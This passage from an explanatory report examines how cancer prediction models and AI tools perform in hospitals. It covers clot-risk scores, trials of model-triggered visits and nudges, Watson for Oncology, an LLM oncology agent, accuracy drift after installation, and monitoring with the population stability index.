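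This balance depends on the cancer. Early treatment often cures bowel cancer, so a patient may die if a GP misses it. Many prostate cancers grow too slowly to kill the patient, so flagging a raised PSA is much more likely to lead to overdiagnosis than flagging anaemia. Pancreatic cancer is hard to treat, and ERICA's researchers left it out partly because they thought that diagnosing it sooner in patients with symptoms was very unlikely to improve survival. That is a reason to look for it before symptoms start, as the Danish and American models try to do, but a trial still has to show that patients found that way live longer.

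## How reliable are the models that guide cancer treatment?

After a cancer diagnosis, software can predict events during treatment, such as blood clots or emergency admissions, or recommend a treatment. Models that predict events are moderately reliable, and randomised trials have tested care based on a few of them. The evidence for systems that recommend a treatment is much weaker.

Predicting an event means estimating what usually happens to similar patients under their usual care, and old records contain many examples of this. To choose between two drugs, a doctor needs to know what would happen to the same patient on each, but the record shows only the outcome on the drug the patient received.

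### How past records can favour the wrong drug

In this made-up example, 200 patients have the same cancer. Doctors tend to give the stronger drug to the sicker patients, and the table shows how many die within a year.

| | Standard drug | Stronger drug |
|---|---|---|
| Fitter patients | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Sicker patients | 12 of 20 (60%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| All patients | 20 of 100 (20%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |

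If the patients in each row are otherwise alike, the stronger drug is better for both fitter and sicker patients. But a model whose only input is the drug each patient received will predict a 37% risk of death with the stronger drug and 20% with the standard one. Those predictions are perfectly calibrated, and they would pass external validation at any hospital whose doctors chose drugs in the same way.

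The predictions become harmful when doctors use them to choose between drugs. If doctors gave all 200 patients the standard drug, 70 would die, compared with 57 under their earlier prescribing habits and 50 if everyone had the stronger drug.

Adding the severity of the illness to the model would solve this, but only if the record contains it. Even the stage of the cancer is often missing. Li, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Risk Score for Cancer-Associated Thrombosis Using Nationwide EHR Data*, could not establish it for 31% of their American patients. An oncologist's impression that someone is too frail for chemotherapy may not be in the record either. Doctors also often keep the harshest treatments for fitter patients, which can cause the opposite error by making those treatments look better than they are. A randomised trial avoids the problem because it assigns treatments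 by chance.

### Predicting blood clots

Cancer and its treatment make blood clots more likely, and a clot that reaches the lungs can kill. Low-dose anticoagulants, which slow clotting, lower the risk but can cause bleeding, so guidelines suggest them for patients at high risk of clots. Clinicians usually estimate that risk with the Khorana score, published in 2008, which adds up points for the type of cancer, obesity and three blood counts. EHR-CAT, a newer score from Li's group, changes the points for cancer type and adds the stage, the type of treatment, a recent hospital stay, an earlier clot, paralysis, and Asian or Pacific Islander race.

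A patient with bowel cancer that has spread, who starts chemotherapy a month after a hospital stay and has a normal weight and blood counts, has a Khorana score of 0, which means a low risk of blood clots. EHR-CAT gives the same patient one point each for bowel cancer, its spread and the hospital stay, and a total of 3 counts as high risk. An Asian patient with the same history would lose a point and fall below the high-risk threshold, so the argument about using race as an input matters here too.

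Li and colleagues applied both scores, without adjusting them, to 732,594 patients in 184 US health systems who started drug treatment for cancer between 2018 and 2023. Of these patients, 4.7% had a clot within six months.

| | Khorana score | EHR-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at six months | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Share of patients classed as high risk | 27% | 37% |
| Share of all clots that occurred in the high-risk group | 44% | 63% |
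| PPV of the high-risk group | 7.6% | 8.1% |

EHR-CAT is better than the Khorana score, but part of its advantage in the third row comes from putting more people in the high-risk group. If the Khorana score's high-risk group were enlarged to the same size by adding patients from its next-highest category, it would include about 53% of the clots. So roughly half of the gain comes from better ranking and half from flagging more people.

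The paper's summary also reports "20% improved accuracy" for EHR-CAT, which is generous, because 20% is the share of patients who changed risk group. The changes were in the right direction on average, since 7.4% of patients who moved to a higher risk group had a clot, compared with 3.2% of those who moved to a lower one. But more than nine in ten of the patients who moved to a higher group had no clot.

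Accuracy varied between hospitals, with an AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 in ten health systems that Li and colleagues picked at random from the larger ones. *Temporal validation of the electronic health record cancer-associated thrombosis model* (La, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.67 among 65,341 US veterans and cites a study of 806 patients in Vienna where it was only 0.55, little better than guessing. The Vienna patients mostly had advanced cancers of types that often cause clots. Much of the score's ability to rank patients comes from distinguishing a pancreatic cancer from an early breast cancer, which an oncologist can do without software. It probably helps much less in a clinic that treats only pancreatic cancer.

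A doctor can decide on treatment by combining a patient's predicted risk with the treatment's effect in a randomised trial. If an anticoagulant halves the risk of a clot, it would prevent about 32 clots among 1,000 patients with an EHR-CAT score of 3, whose risk is 6.3%, but only six or seven among 1,000 patients with a score of 0 or less, whose risk is 1.3%. If the drug also causes ten serious bleeds per 1,000 patients, it is probably worth taking for the first group but not the second. Li and colleagues helped to make this calculation valid by leaving out patients already taking anticoagulants, whose treatment would have lowered the clot rate and made some high-risk patients look safe.

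The calculation is less reliable for patients unlike those in the trials. In Li and colleagues' data, 26% of patients had a feature, such as a brain tumour or recent bleeding, that would have excluded them from the anticoagulant trials. Of these, 7.2% bled within six months, compared with 2.4% of the others. An anticoagulant could easily do them more harm than good, and EHR-CAT doesn't estimate that harm. Neither study tested whether patients have fewer clots when their doctors use the score.

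### Extra visits during radiotherapy

*System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that used a model to select which patients should see a clinician more often. The trial ran at Duke University's cancer centre in North Carolina in the first half of 2019. Every Friday, the model used health records and treatment plans to score outpatients who had started radiotherapy that week. It flagged those with at least a 10% risk of an emergency visit or unplanned admission during treatment.

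The model scored 963 courses of radiotherapy. The researchers randomly assigned 311 of the courses it flagged to either the usual weekly check-up or a compulsory second check-up each week. Patients needed emergency care or admission in 22.3% of courses with the usual check-ups (35 courses) and 12.3% of those with the extra ones (19 courses), a difference of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 18.3). Because these numbers are small, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Patients and staff knew who was having the extra check-ups, which may have affected decisions about going to hospital.

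The trial shows that extra visits help patients whom this model flags. Like the BRIDGE trial, it compared only flagged patients, so it does not show that the model selects patients better than a nurse or a simple checklist would. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and planned a trial to compare the model's selections with clinicians'. They also asked clinicians to estimate the risks of patients in the extra-visit group, but the clinicians already knew that the model had estimated those risks at 10% or more, and their own estimates clustered around 10%.

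Some way of choosing patients for extra visits is clearly useful. Only 2.7% of the unflagged courses led to emergency care or admission. If extra visits cut that rate by the same proportion as in the flagged group, they would spare about one unflagged patient in 100 such care, compared with ten in 100 flagged patients.

Clinicians completed 444 extra visits at a median of five minutes each, or about 37 hours in total. One extra visit in five never took place, mostly because staff missed the alert or patients forgot. Running the model took more time than the visits. *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2022) reports that a physics trainee spent about five hours a week extracting and checking the data, and the lead investigator spent another hour and a half producing the predictions and placing alerts by hand. That adds up to roughly 140 hours over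 the 22 weeks or so in which the model ran. Better links between the hospital's systems would remove much of this work, but a hospital copying the trial today may not have them.

SHIELD-RT also shows how acting on a prediction can make it look wrong. In the group with extra visits, the model's predicted risks were higher than the observed rate, as expected if the visits worked. If Duke retrained the model on those patients without data on the visits, the model would rate such patients as low risk and might stop flagging the people who needed the visits most.

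The SHIELD-RT model was less accurate in a community health system than at Duke. *Community-Based Health System Validation of the SHIELD-RT Machine Learning Model*, by Elia, Benson and colleagues, tested it on 1,047 courses of radiotherapy. The AUROC was 0.755, compared with 0.851 among the Duke patients who had ordinary check-ups, and the model missed 42% of the courses that led to emergency care or admission. Still, 23.3% of the flagged courses led to emergency care or admission, compared with 5.0% of the rest, so clinicians could use the model to decide who gets extra visits. But the study used past records, and nobody in it received an extra visit.

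### Prompts to talk about dying

Oncologists tend to overestimate how long their patients will live, and many patients die before anyone asks what matters to them. A serious-illness conversation is a structured discussion of what the patient understands about the illness and wants from treatment. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested whether predictions of death would lead to more of these conversations at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics.

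Each week, a model used health records to estimate every patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues', and a list of up to six of the following week's highest-risk patients, all with a risk of at least 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider the conversation, unless the clinician had opted out. Groups of clinics started the programme in random order, so the researchers could compare clinics that had it with clinics still waiting.

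Clinicians recorded a conversation in 3.6% of high-risk encounters without the programme and 15.2% with it. The trial cannot show how much of the increase came from the predictions and how much from the emails and texts. But clinics waiting to start the programme were already receiving weekly emails that compared colleagues, so those comparisons were probably not the main cause.

A later trial at the same institution supports that reading. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) kept the text reminders for the clinicians of all 4,450 high-risk patients and tested two additions. The share of patients with a recorded conversation within six months was 11.2% with reminders alone, 11.5% when clinicians also received comparisons with colleagues, 11.5% when patients instead received a short questionnaire before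 the visit, and 14.1% with both additions. More than 80% of the patients still had no recorded conversation, so by then the obstacle was evidently something other than knowing who was at risk, perhaps time, or reluctance among clinicians or patients.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the original trial's longer follow-up, covered 20,506 patients over 40 weeks and found that the rise in conversations lasted. They took place in 13.5% of high-risk encounters, up from 3.4% before the nudges. The model, which later lost some accuracy, had flagged 56% of the patients who died during the study. Conversations also became more common with patients it had not flagged, so part of the effect came from reminding doctors about these conversations in general.

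Among patients who died, the share who had chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. This result matters most to patients, but it is shaky. The counts alone give an odds ratio of about 0.70, but adjusting for clinic and calendar period lowered it to 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57), so the size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustment being right. Among the flagged patients, whom the programme was meant for, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. Hospital deaths, intensive care use and hospice use did not change, and the researchers did not measure patients' quality of life.

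A stronger prompt had a larger effect on care in a trial at a community oncology network. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, used an algorithm in the health record to identify 562 patients with advanced cancer. For one group, the software ordered a palliative care consultation by default, and oncologists had to give a reason if they declined it. In that group, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care, and 6% received cancer drugs near the end of life, compared with 16%. As in the radiotherapy trial, the software had flagged patients in both groups, so the difference came from the default order and the required reason for declining it.

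### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, and by 2018 IBM claimed that 230 hospitals worldwide used its cancer and genomics products. That July, the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

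According to the documents, the bad recommendations were largely due to how the software was trained. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* reports that the trainers had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, and that the recommendations came from a few specialists. This method avoids the mistake in the two-drug example, because the software never tries to work out from old records which drug was better. But the software can only be as good as the specialists it imitates, and a small set of invented patients will not include many of the difficult combinations of conditions that real patients have, such as lung cancer with failing kidneys.

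Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe recommendations had come up during testing, and IBM said it had improved the software through 11 releases over the previous year (Advisory Board, 2018). Both replies may be true, and testing is meant to find dangerous errors, but IBM was selling the product to hospitals while its own staff were describing these faults, and the hospitals could not see the documents. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm.

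Supporters of Watson could cite a January 2018 study, mentioned by The Daily Dot, in which its breast cancer treatment recommendations matched those of one hospital's tumour board more than 90% of the time. A tumour board is a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a plan for each patient.

Software can agree with the board 90% of the time and still do poorly on hard cases, because many breast cancers have an obvious standard treatment. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have such a cancer, and the software matches the board on all 80 but on only 10 of the other 20, the patients for whom a doctor might want advice. Its agreement rate would still be 90%. The rate also doesn't show how serious the disagreements are. All ten could be equally good alternatives, or they could include a drug that would kill the patient.

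Agreement with a board is also a poor measure of benefit. Boards make mistakes, and software that agreed with one every time would add nothing to that hospital's decisions. A board elsewhere may choose differently for good reasons, such as the price of a drug or the distance to a radiotherapy machine. To find out whether Watson improved care, researchers would have had to study the cases where Watson and the board disagreed, and then follow the patients. Ideally, specialists would have judged both plans without knowing which came from the software.

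### Language models and agents

Unlike Watson, large language models don't need specialists to enter rules or sample cases for each cancer. In 2025 Ferber and colleagues described an oncology agent in *Nature Cancer*. An agent is a language model that can run other programs and use their results. They built theirs on GPT-4 and gave it programs that predict certain genetic changes from pictures of tumour tissue, a program that outlines tumours on scans, and access to medical literature and a database of cancer mutations.

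On 20 realistic but constructed patient cases, the agent used appropriate tools 87.5% of the time, reached correct conclusions 91.0% of the time and cited the relevant guidelines accurately 75.5% of the time. Its decisions scored 87.2% for accuracy, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 on its own, so the tools made a large difference. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but that finding will probably hold for newer models.

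The test provides less evidence about safety. Each of the 20 patients is 5% of the total, so 91.0% must be a share of smaller units, such as separate statements, rather than of patients. A plan with nine correct statements and a tenth that recommends an anticoagulant for a patient whose cancer has spread to the brain would score 90%, but it could kill the patient. A useful report would give the number of patients whose plan contained at least one dangerous error, and would separate wrong recommendations from omissions, such as a missing test or an overlooked drug interaction.

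Twenty cases are too few to establish how often an agent makes dangerous errors. If it made none in 20 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about one in seven. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 patients in a row without a dangerous error. They should be real patients, taken in the order in which they came to the tumour board, because real records contain contradictory notes and have missing scans, while constructed cases usually don't. Ferber and colleagues also mainly compared the agent with GPT-4 alone, but a hospital would want to know how it compares with its own oncologists and whether they do better with it than without it.

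The best argument for these systems is access to expertise. A large cancer centre has a specialist for each type of tumour, whereas an oncologist in a small hospital may treat all of them and see some only once a year. The fair comparison is with the care that oncologist's patients would otherwise get, and a system somewhat worse than a New York specialist could still improve on it. But a doctor who rarely sees a cancer is also the least likely to notice when the software is wrong about it, so the systems have to be tested in small hospitals, even if they get good results at a large centre.

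Supporters also argue that software can keep up with changing guidelines better than a busy doctor. IBM made this case for Watson, whose updates added national guidelines for several cancers. An agent that searches the current literature need not wait for a new release. But it can find the right guideline and misread it, or apply it to the wrong patient. In Ferber and colleagues' test of an agent built to look up sources, about one guideline citation in four was missing or inaccurate. A doctor can at least check a citation in a minute or two, which is harder with a risk score alone.

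Following guidelines also partly solves the problem of the two drugs for a language model. Many guideline recommendations are based on randomised trials, so a system that matches patients to those recommendations can use the trials' estimates of what each treatment does instead of estimating this from old records. This works best for patients who resemble those in the trials. There may be no such trial for an 82-year-old with kidney disease and two cancers, and in that case the language model has little more evidence than the doctor.

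## Why do models lose accuracy after they are installed?

An installed model stays the same while the hospital around it changes. Its formula reflects the patients, record-keeping and treatments of the years its training data came from, so its predictions can become less accurate even if the software works correctly. This drift has four main causes: the patients change, staff record their information differently, the link between the inputs and the outcome changes (for example, when a new treatment lengthens survival), or doctors act on the model's predictions and so change the outcomes.

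### Different patients

A model can stay accurate when its mix of patients changes. Suppose a lung cancer model gives patients with early disease a 10% risk of dying within a year and patients whose cancer has spread a 60% risk. If the share with spread rises from 30% to 40%, the overall death rate and the average prediction both rise from 25% to 30%, and each patient's predicted risk is still right. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual terms, covariate drift for a change in the mix of inputs and concept drift for a change in the link between inputs and outcome.

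Something like this made-up case happened to American lung cancer patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* found that modestly more patients had metastatic disease at diagnosis and that patients waited longer for treatment. A model that predicted death within 12 months from facts known at diagnosis still stayed calibrated in later patients, with an AUROC of 0.840. No hospital was using the model, but the result shows that a model can stay calibrated when the mix of patients changes if its inputs describe the change.

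Predictions become less accurate when the patients change in a way that the model's inputs don't record. Suppose a cancer centre starts to accept patients for whom earlier drugs have failed elsewhere. If its records don't include those treatments, the model will give the new patients the same risk as otherwise similar previous patients, and more of them will die than it predicts.

### Different records

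A change in how data are recorded can give the software wrong information about patients whose health has not changed. For example, if a laboratory switched from reporting haemoglobin in grams per decilitre to grams per litre, a man's result of 9.6 would arrive as 96, and software that looked for values below 10 would no longer count him as anaemic. Somebody would probably notice this error, because every anaemia alert would disappear at once.

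Smaller changes are harder to spot. If a laboratory switched to a PSA test that read 15% lower, a man who would have had a result of 4.5 would get 3.8, and a rule with a cut-off of 4 would miss him. If an EHR upgrade moved smoking history to a new field, a lung cancer model might keep reading the old one and treat the blank as "never smoked". *Validation is not enough* calls this workflow-induced drift, a term it also uses for data that arrive later than they used to. Published measurements of such faults in cancer models seem scarce, perhaps because hospitals that find one correct it without publishing.

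### Better treatment

When treatment improves, patients have a better outlook than earlier patients with the same age, tumour and test results, so a model built on the earlier patients' data overestimates their risk. This happened with PREDICT, a web-based tool that forecasts survival after breast cancer surgery. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* compares version 2.2 with its replacement, version 3.0, in English cancer registry data. In the largest group, 87,182 women with oestrogen-receptor-positive cancers, 2,228 died of breast cancer within five years. Version 2.2 predicted 3,527 deaths, or 58% too many, and version 3.0 predicted 2,262. Version 2.2 predicted too many deaths in every group, as its developers expected, because survival had improved since they collected its data.

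Studies in other countries also found version 2.2 too pessimistic, but they are weaker evidence of drift because the country changed as well as the period. *Validation of the postoperative prognostication tool PREDICT version 2.2 and 3.0* covers a national cancer hospital in Japan, where 95.8% of women with oestrogen-receptor-negative cancers were alive after five years. Version 2.2 had predicted 77.4% and version 3.0 86.9%. Since even the new version was about nine points too low, much of the error probably comes from differences between Japanese and English patients or their care.

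Some models are already out of date when they are installed. To predict ten-year survival, developers need patients diagnosed at least ten years ago, who had the treatments of that time. Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, propose using the whole dataset to estimate how much each input matters, but only data from recent years to set the overall level of survival.

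### Calibration usually fails first

A model's risk estimates can become badly wrong while it still ranks patients well. Davis and colleagues built several models to predict kidney injury in hospital, using data from American veterans admitted in 2003, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises the result: discrimination stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same years, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, patients became older, and more of them had a history of cancer.

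The same article describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In 2001, British and Irish surgical patients had an average predicted risk of 5.6% and an actual death rate of 4.1%. By 2011, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the O:E ratio dropped from 0.73 to 0.37. Surgeons were presumably operating on patients with higher risk scores and getting better results.

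Calibration tends to fail first because many changes affect most patients in the same direction. If better care halves everyone's risk, the O:E ratio halves, but the patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does not change. In Chinese breast cancer patients, for example, *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool* found that version 3.0 ranked patients no better than version 2.2, with AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.77. But version 3.0 underestimated five-year survival by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for version 2.2.

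A model ranks patients by risk less accurately when a change helps some of them much more than others. Some newer breast cancer drugs work only against HER2-positive tumours, which have a lot of a protein called HER2 and used to have a poor outlook. A model trained before those drugs were available could rank a woman with such a tumour above others who are now at greater risk. *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* reports that PREDICT overestimated deaths particularly in Swedish women with HER2-positive cancers.

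### A mortality model in the pandemic

The best-documented case of drift in an installed cancer model involves the University of Pennsylvania model that prompts oncologists to hold serious-illness conversations with patients whose predicted risk of dying within 180 days is at least 10%. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 visits in 2019 and 2020, comparing the period before the pandemic with June to December 2020 and leaving out the first three months of disruption.

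| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged as high risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Observed deaths within six months | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Sensitivity, each patient's first visit | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Sensitivity, a random visit for each patient | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Visits with no recent blood tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |
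| Visits by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |

On the main measure, the model went from missing about 41 of every 100 patients who died to missing about 58. The patients' age, race, insurance and number of other illnesses had hardly changed, and neither had the blood results of those who were tested.

The main explanation is that patients had fewer blood tests. From earlier patterns, Parikh and colleagues expected 81.2% of the later visits to follow a blood test in the previous six months, but only 75.9% did. The model gave patients without blood tests an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the others. Before 2020, that was probably reasonable, since doctors order fewer tests for patients who are doing well. In 2020, a very ill patient might have had no tests because he was afraid to visit a hospital, but the missing tests would still have lowered his predicted risk.

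Missing tests explain only about two-fifths of the 2.2-point fall in the average prediction. The share of visits without tests rose by 6.4 points, and patients without tests scored about 14.5 points lower than tested patients had before the pandemic. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 0.9 points. The rest came mostly from lower scores among patients who did have tests. Some of them may have had fewer tests or diagnoses on record than usual, and some may have been healthier, since the observed death rate also fell. Telemedicine by itself seems to have mattered little, since telemedicine patients scored only about one point lower than those seen in person.

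The fall in sensitivity may also be partly due to how patients were selected. Parikh and colleagues measured sensitivity in patients who appeared in only one of the two periods. Those in the later group had not visited the clinics in the 14 months before the pandemic, so many were probably new and had short records. The earlier group would have included people already in treatment when the study began, with months of results on file. The model has the least data at a new patient's first visit, which could explain why sensitivity fell more at first visits (16.5 points) than at random ones (11.7 points).

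The later journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), is more cautious. It still reports a substantial and sustained decline in the identification of high-risk patients, but says that calibration and overall discrimination "did not markedly decline" and that fewer blood tests "may have contributed". These findings are compatible because the average prediction fell by 17% and the death rate by 14%, so the ratio between them barely changed. But the 10% threshold did not change, and fewer of the patients who died scored above it. This reversed the usual order, and a hospital that checked only the AUROC and the O:E ratio could have missed the problem.

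The timing points to the pandemic. The share of flagged visits had been falling by about a quarter of a percentage point a month, then dropped by nearly seven points, and rose by about 0.8 points a month in the second half of 2020. But patients with few tests are a problem for such models in ordinary years too. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* found that in 36.1% of cancer deaths the predicted risk rose only very close to death, and that these patients had fewer visits.

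The pandemic affected other models differently. Parikh and colleagues cite a study in which alerts from a hospital model rose by 43%, partly because hospitals cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Cabanillas Silva (2024) tested several hospital risk models over multiple years and found neither a surge in alerts nor a loss of accuracy during the pandemic, although calibration shifted for some uses.

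### When drift changes a decision

A model can lose accuracy without being out of date. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) propose training a second model on recent data and comparing it with the old one on the same recent patients. Suppose the old model's AUROC has fallen from 0.80 to 0.75. If the new model also reaches only 0.75, the patients have become harder to tell apart, and replacing the old model would gain nothing. If the new model reaches 0.80, keeping the old one makes predictions less accurate than they could be. Ji, Alaa and Sontag also ask which groups of patients lose most from the outdated model, since a small average loss can hide a large one in a minority.

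A real loss of accuracy changes a patient's care only if it moves the prediction across the point where doctors would decide differently. The English women with receptor-positive cancers had an average five-year risk of 2.6%, but the old version of PREDICT gave 4.0%. If chemotherapy prevented a quarter of the deaths, it would save one woman in 100 according to PREDICT's figure, but really about one in 160. Some women would accept chemotherapy if it saved one in 100 but refuse it if it saved one in 160. For a woman with a predicted risk of 40% and a true risk of 25%, the error is ten times larger, but chemotherapy would still save about six in 100 women like her, and most would probably accept it.

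The Pennsylvania model is at the harmful end of this range. When blood tests were missing, a dying patient who should have scored 30% could score 1.5%, far below the 10% threshold. By contrast, if a clinic's patients become two years older on average, the covariate drift is measurable, but a model that uses age correctly will adjust each prediction.

### When a useful prediction looks wrong

A model can appear to lose accuracy because it helps patients. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, and its model correctly gives 100 of them a 30% risk of an emergency admission, which is above the clinic's 20% threshold.

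1. Before anyone acts on the flags, 30 of the 100 flagged patients are admitted, as the model predicted.
2. The clinic gives flagged patients extra visits, which halve the risk. Now 15 are admitted. The O:E ratio in this group falls from 1 to 0.5 and the PPV from 30% to 15%, so the model seems to exaggerate the risk twofold.
3. The hospital retrains the model on these records, without data on the extra visits. The new model learns that such patients have a 15% risk, which is below the threshold, and stops flagging them.
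4. The extra visits stop, and 30 of the 100 are admitted again.

The next retraining would put these patients back above the threshold, so their care could alternate between good and poor with every update. The first two steps resemble what happened in Duke's trial of extra check-ups during radiotherapy.

One remedy, proposed in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, is to give less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. But if doctors act on nearly every flag, the model will have almost no uninfluenced outcomes to learn from among high-risk patients, and high-risk patients are the ones for whom the hospital most needs accurate predictions.

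### When a harmful prediction looks right

Feedback can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The hospital wants to treat fewer people because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prediction, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

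The following numbers are invented to show the effect on the AUROC. There are 100 patients of each type, and radiotherapy does not affect survival in patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only good predictions treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

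Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC improves because the two groups' outcomes now differ more, which makes the groups easier to tell apart.

A calibration check would reveal a change here, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of these patients survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after installation cannot have improved treatment. This is because either doctors treated the same patients as before or the treatment they changed had no effect. If doctors were already withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, the model would stay calibrated and prolong the existing harm.

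A badly calibrated model can also appear to improve. A model might predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when 40% survive with treatment. If doctors then withdrew the treatment and survival fell to 20%, a hospital that first checked calibration after installation would find that predicted and actual survival matched.

The formal argument rests on simple assumptions. The model has one yes-or-no input, doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody, they now follow the threshold exactly, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under those conditions, the change in AUROC shows whether the new policy helped or harmed patients:

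| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

Real oncologists use many inputs and don't always follow a score, which would weaken the effect. The evidence is also entirely theoretical. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse, even without extreme treatment effects. The problem can therefore arise under ordinary conditions, but the simulations don't show how often it does.

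The danger is greatest where doctors reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good outlook. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excluded patients who had received stem-cell transplants, a common treatment for blood cancers, their survival might worsen. ECMO might later improve enough to be worthwhile for them, but the hospital would not find out because it would no longer be treating such patients with it.

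Doctors can lose the chance to learn even when the prediction harms nobody. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the patient would have died anyway and the prediction changed only how they died. The doctor sees a correct prediction but cannot tell this patient from one whom treatment would have saved.

Most cancer tools in health records are in the bottom row of the table, because they direct extra tests, visits or drugs to high-risk patients. For these tools, a falling AUROC can mean that the tool is working, and a hospital that switched it off for that reason could lose something effective. But this interpretation holds only if nothing else has changed. In Pennsylvania in 2020, the model identified a smaller share of the dying patients at a time when many people were missing their blood tests, so the fall in sensitivity was not evidence that the prompts were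 keeping patients alive.

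## How is a loss of accuracy found and corrected?

A hospital can notice within a day that the data going into a cancer model have changed, but it may need years to find out whether the predictions have become less accurate, because it has to wait to see which patients develop cancer. Anything it can measure sooner is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

| What the hospital watches | When it is available | What a change may mean |
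|---|---|---|
| Input data, such as the share of patients with no recent blood test | The same day | A broken data feed, or different patients |
| Risk scores and the number of patients flagged | The same day | More or fewer alerts than the clinic planned for |
| What clinicians do after an alert | Weeks | Alerts that doctors find wrong or useless |
| Cancers | Months to years | Predictions that are too high or too low |

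Checking accuracy takes longest for screening models. If a hospital starts using a five-year breast cancer model in January 2027, it can't finish checking the first year's predictions until the end of 2032, and registry data may take another year to arrive. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* calls direct tracking of accuracy ideal but impractical, because staff would have to follow individual patients for years and some patients would need tests outside their normal care.

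Hospitals can shorten the wait by counting an earlier event. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of using 30-day readmissions in place of 90-day readmissions. For a cancer model, hospitals might count biopsies or urgent referrals. These are poor substitutes if the model's own alerts lead to them, because referrals would then rise with the number of alerts even if the model were useless. A hospital could also check a five-year model after one year, but if it expects 50 cancers over the five years, only about ten will have appeared.

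### Have the patients or their data changed?

The usual measure of change in inputs or scores is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from banking. Lenders have the same problem as cancer clinics, since they can't judge a prediction of default until the loan has run for a year or so. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain that banks therefore check whether current customers still resemble the people whose data built the model. The index sorts people into bands and compares the share in each band with a baseline:

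PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ), where qᵢ is the share in band i at the baseline and pᵢ is the share now.

In the following made-up clinic, the software flags everyone in the high-risk band.

| Risk band | Baseline | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 85% | 0.0029 |
| Medium | 8% | 11% | 0.0096 |
| High | 2% | 4% | 0.0139 |

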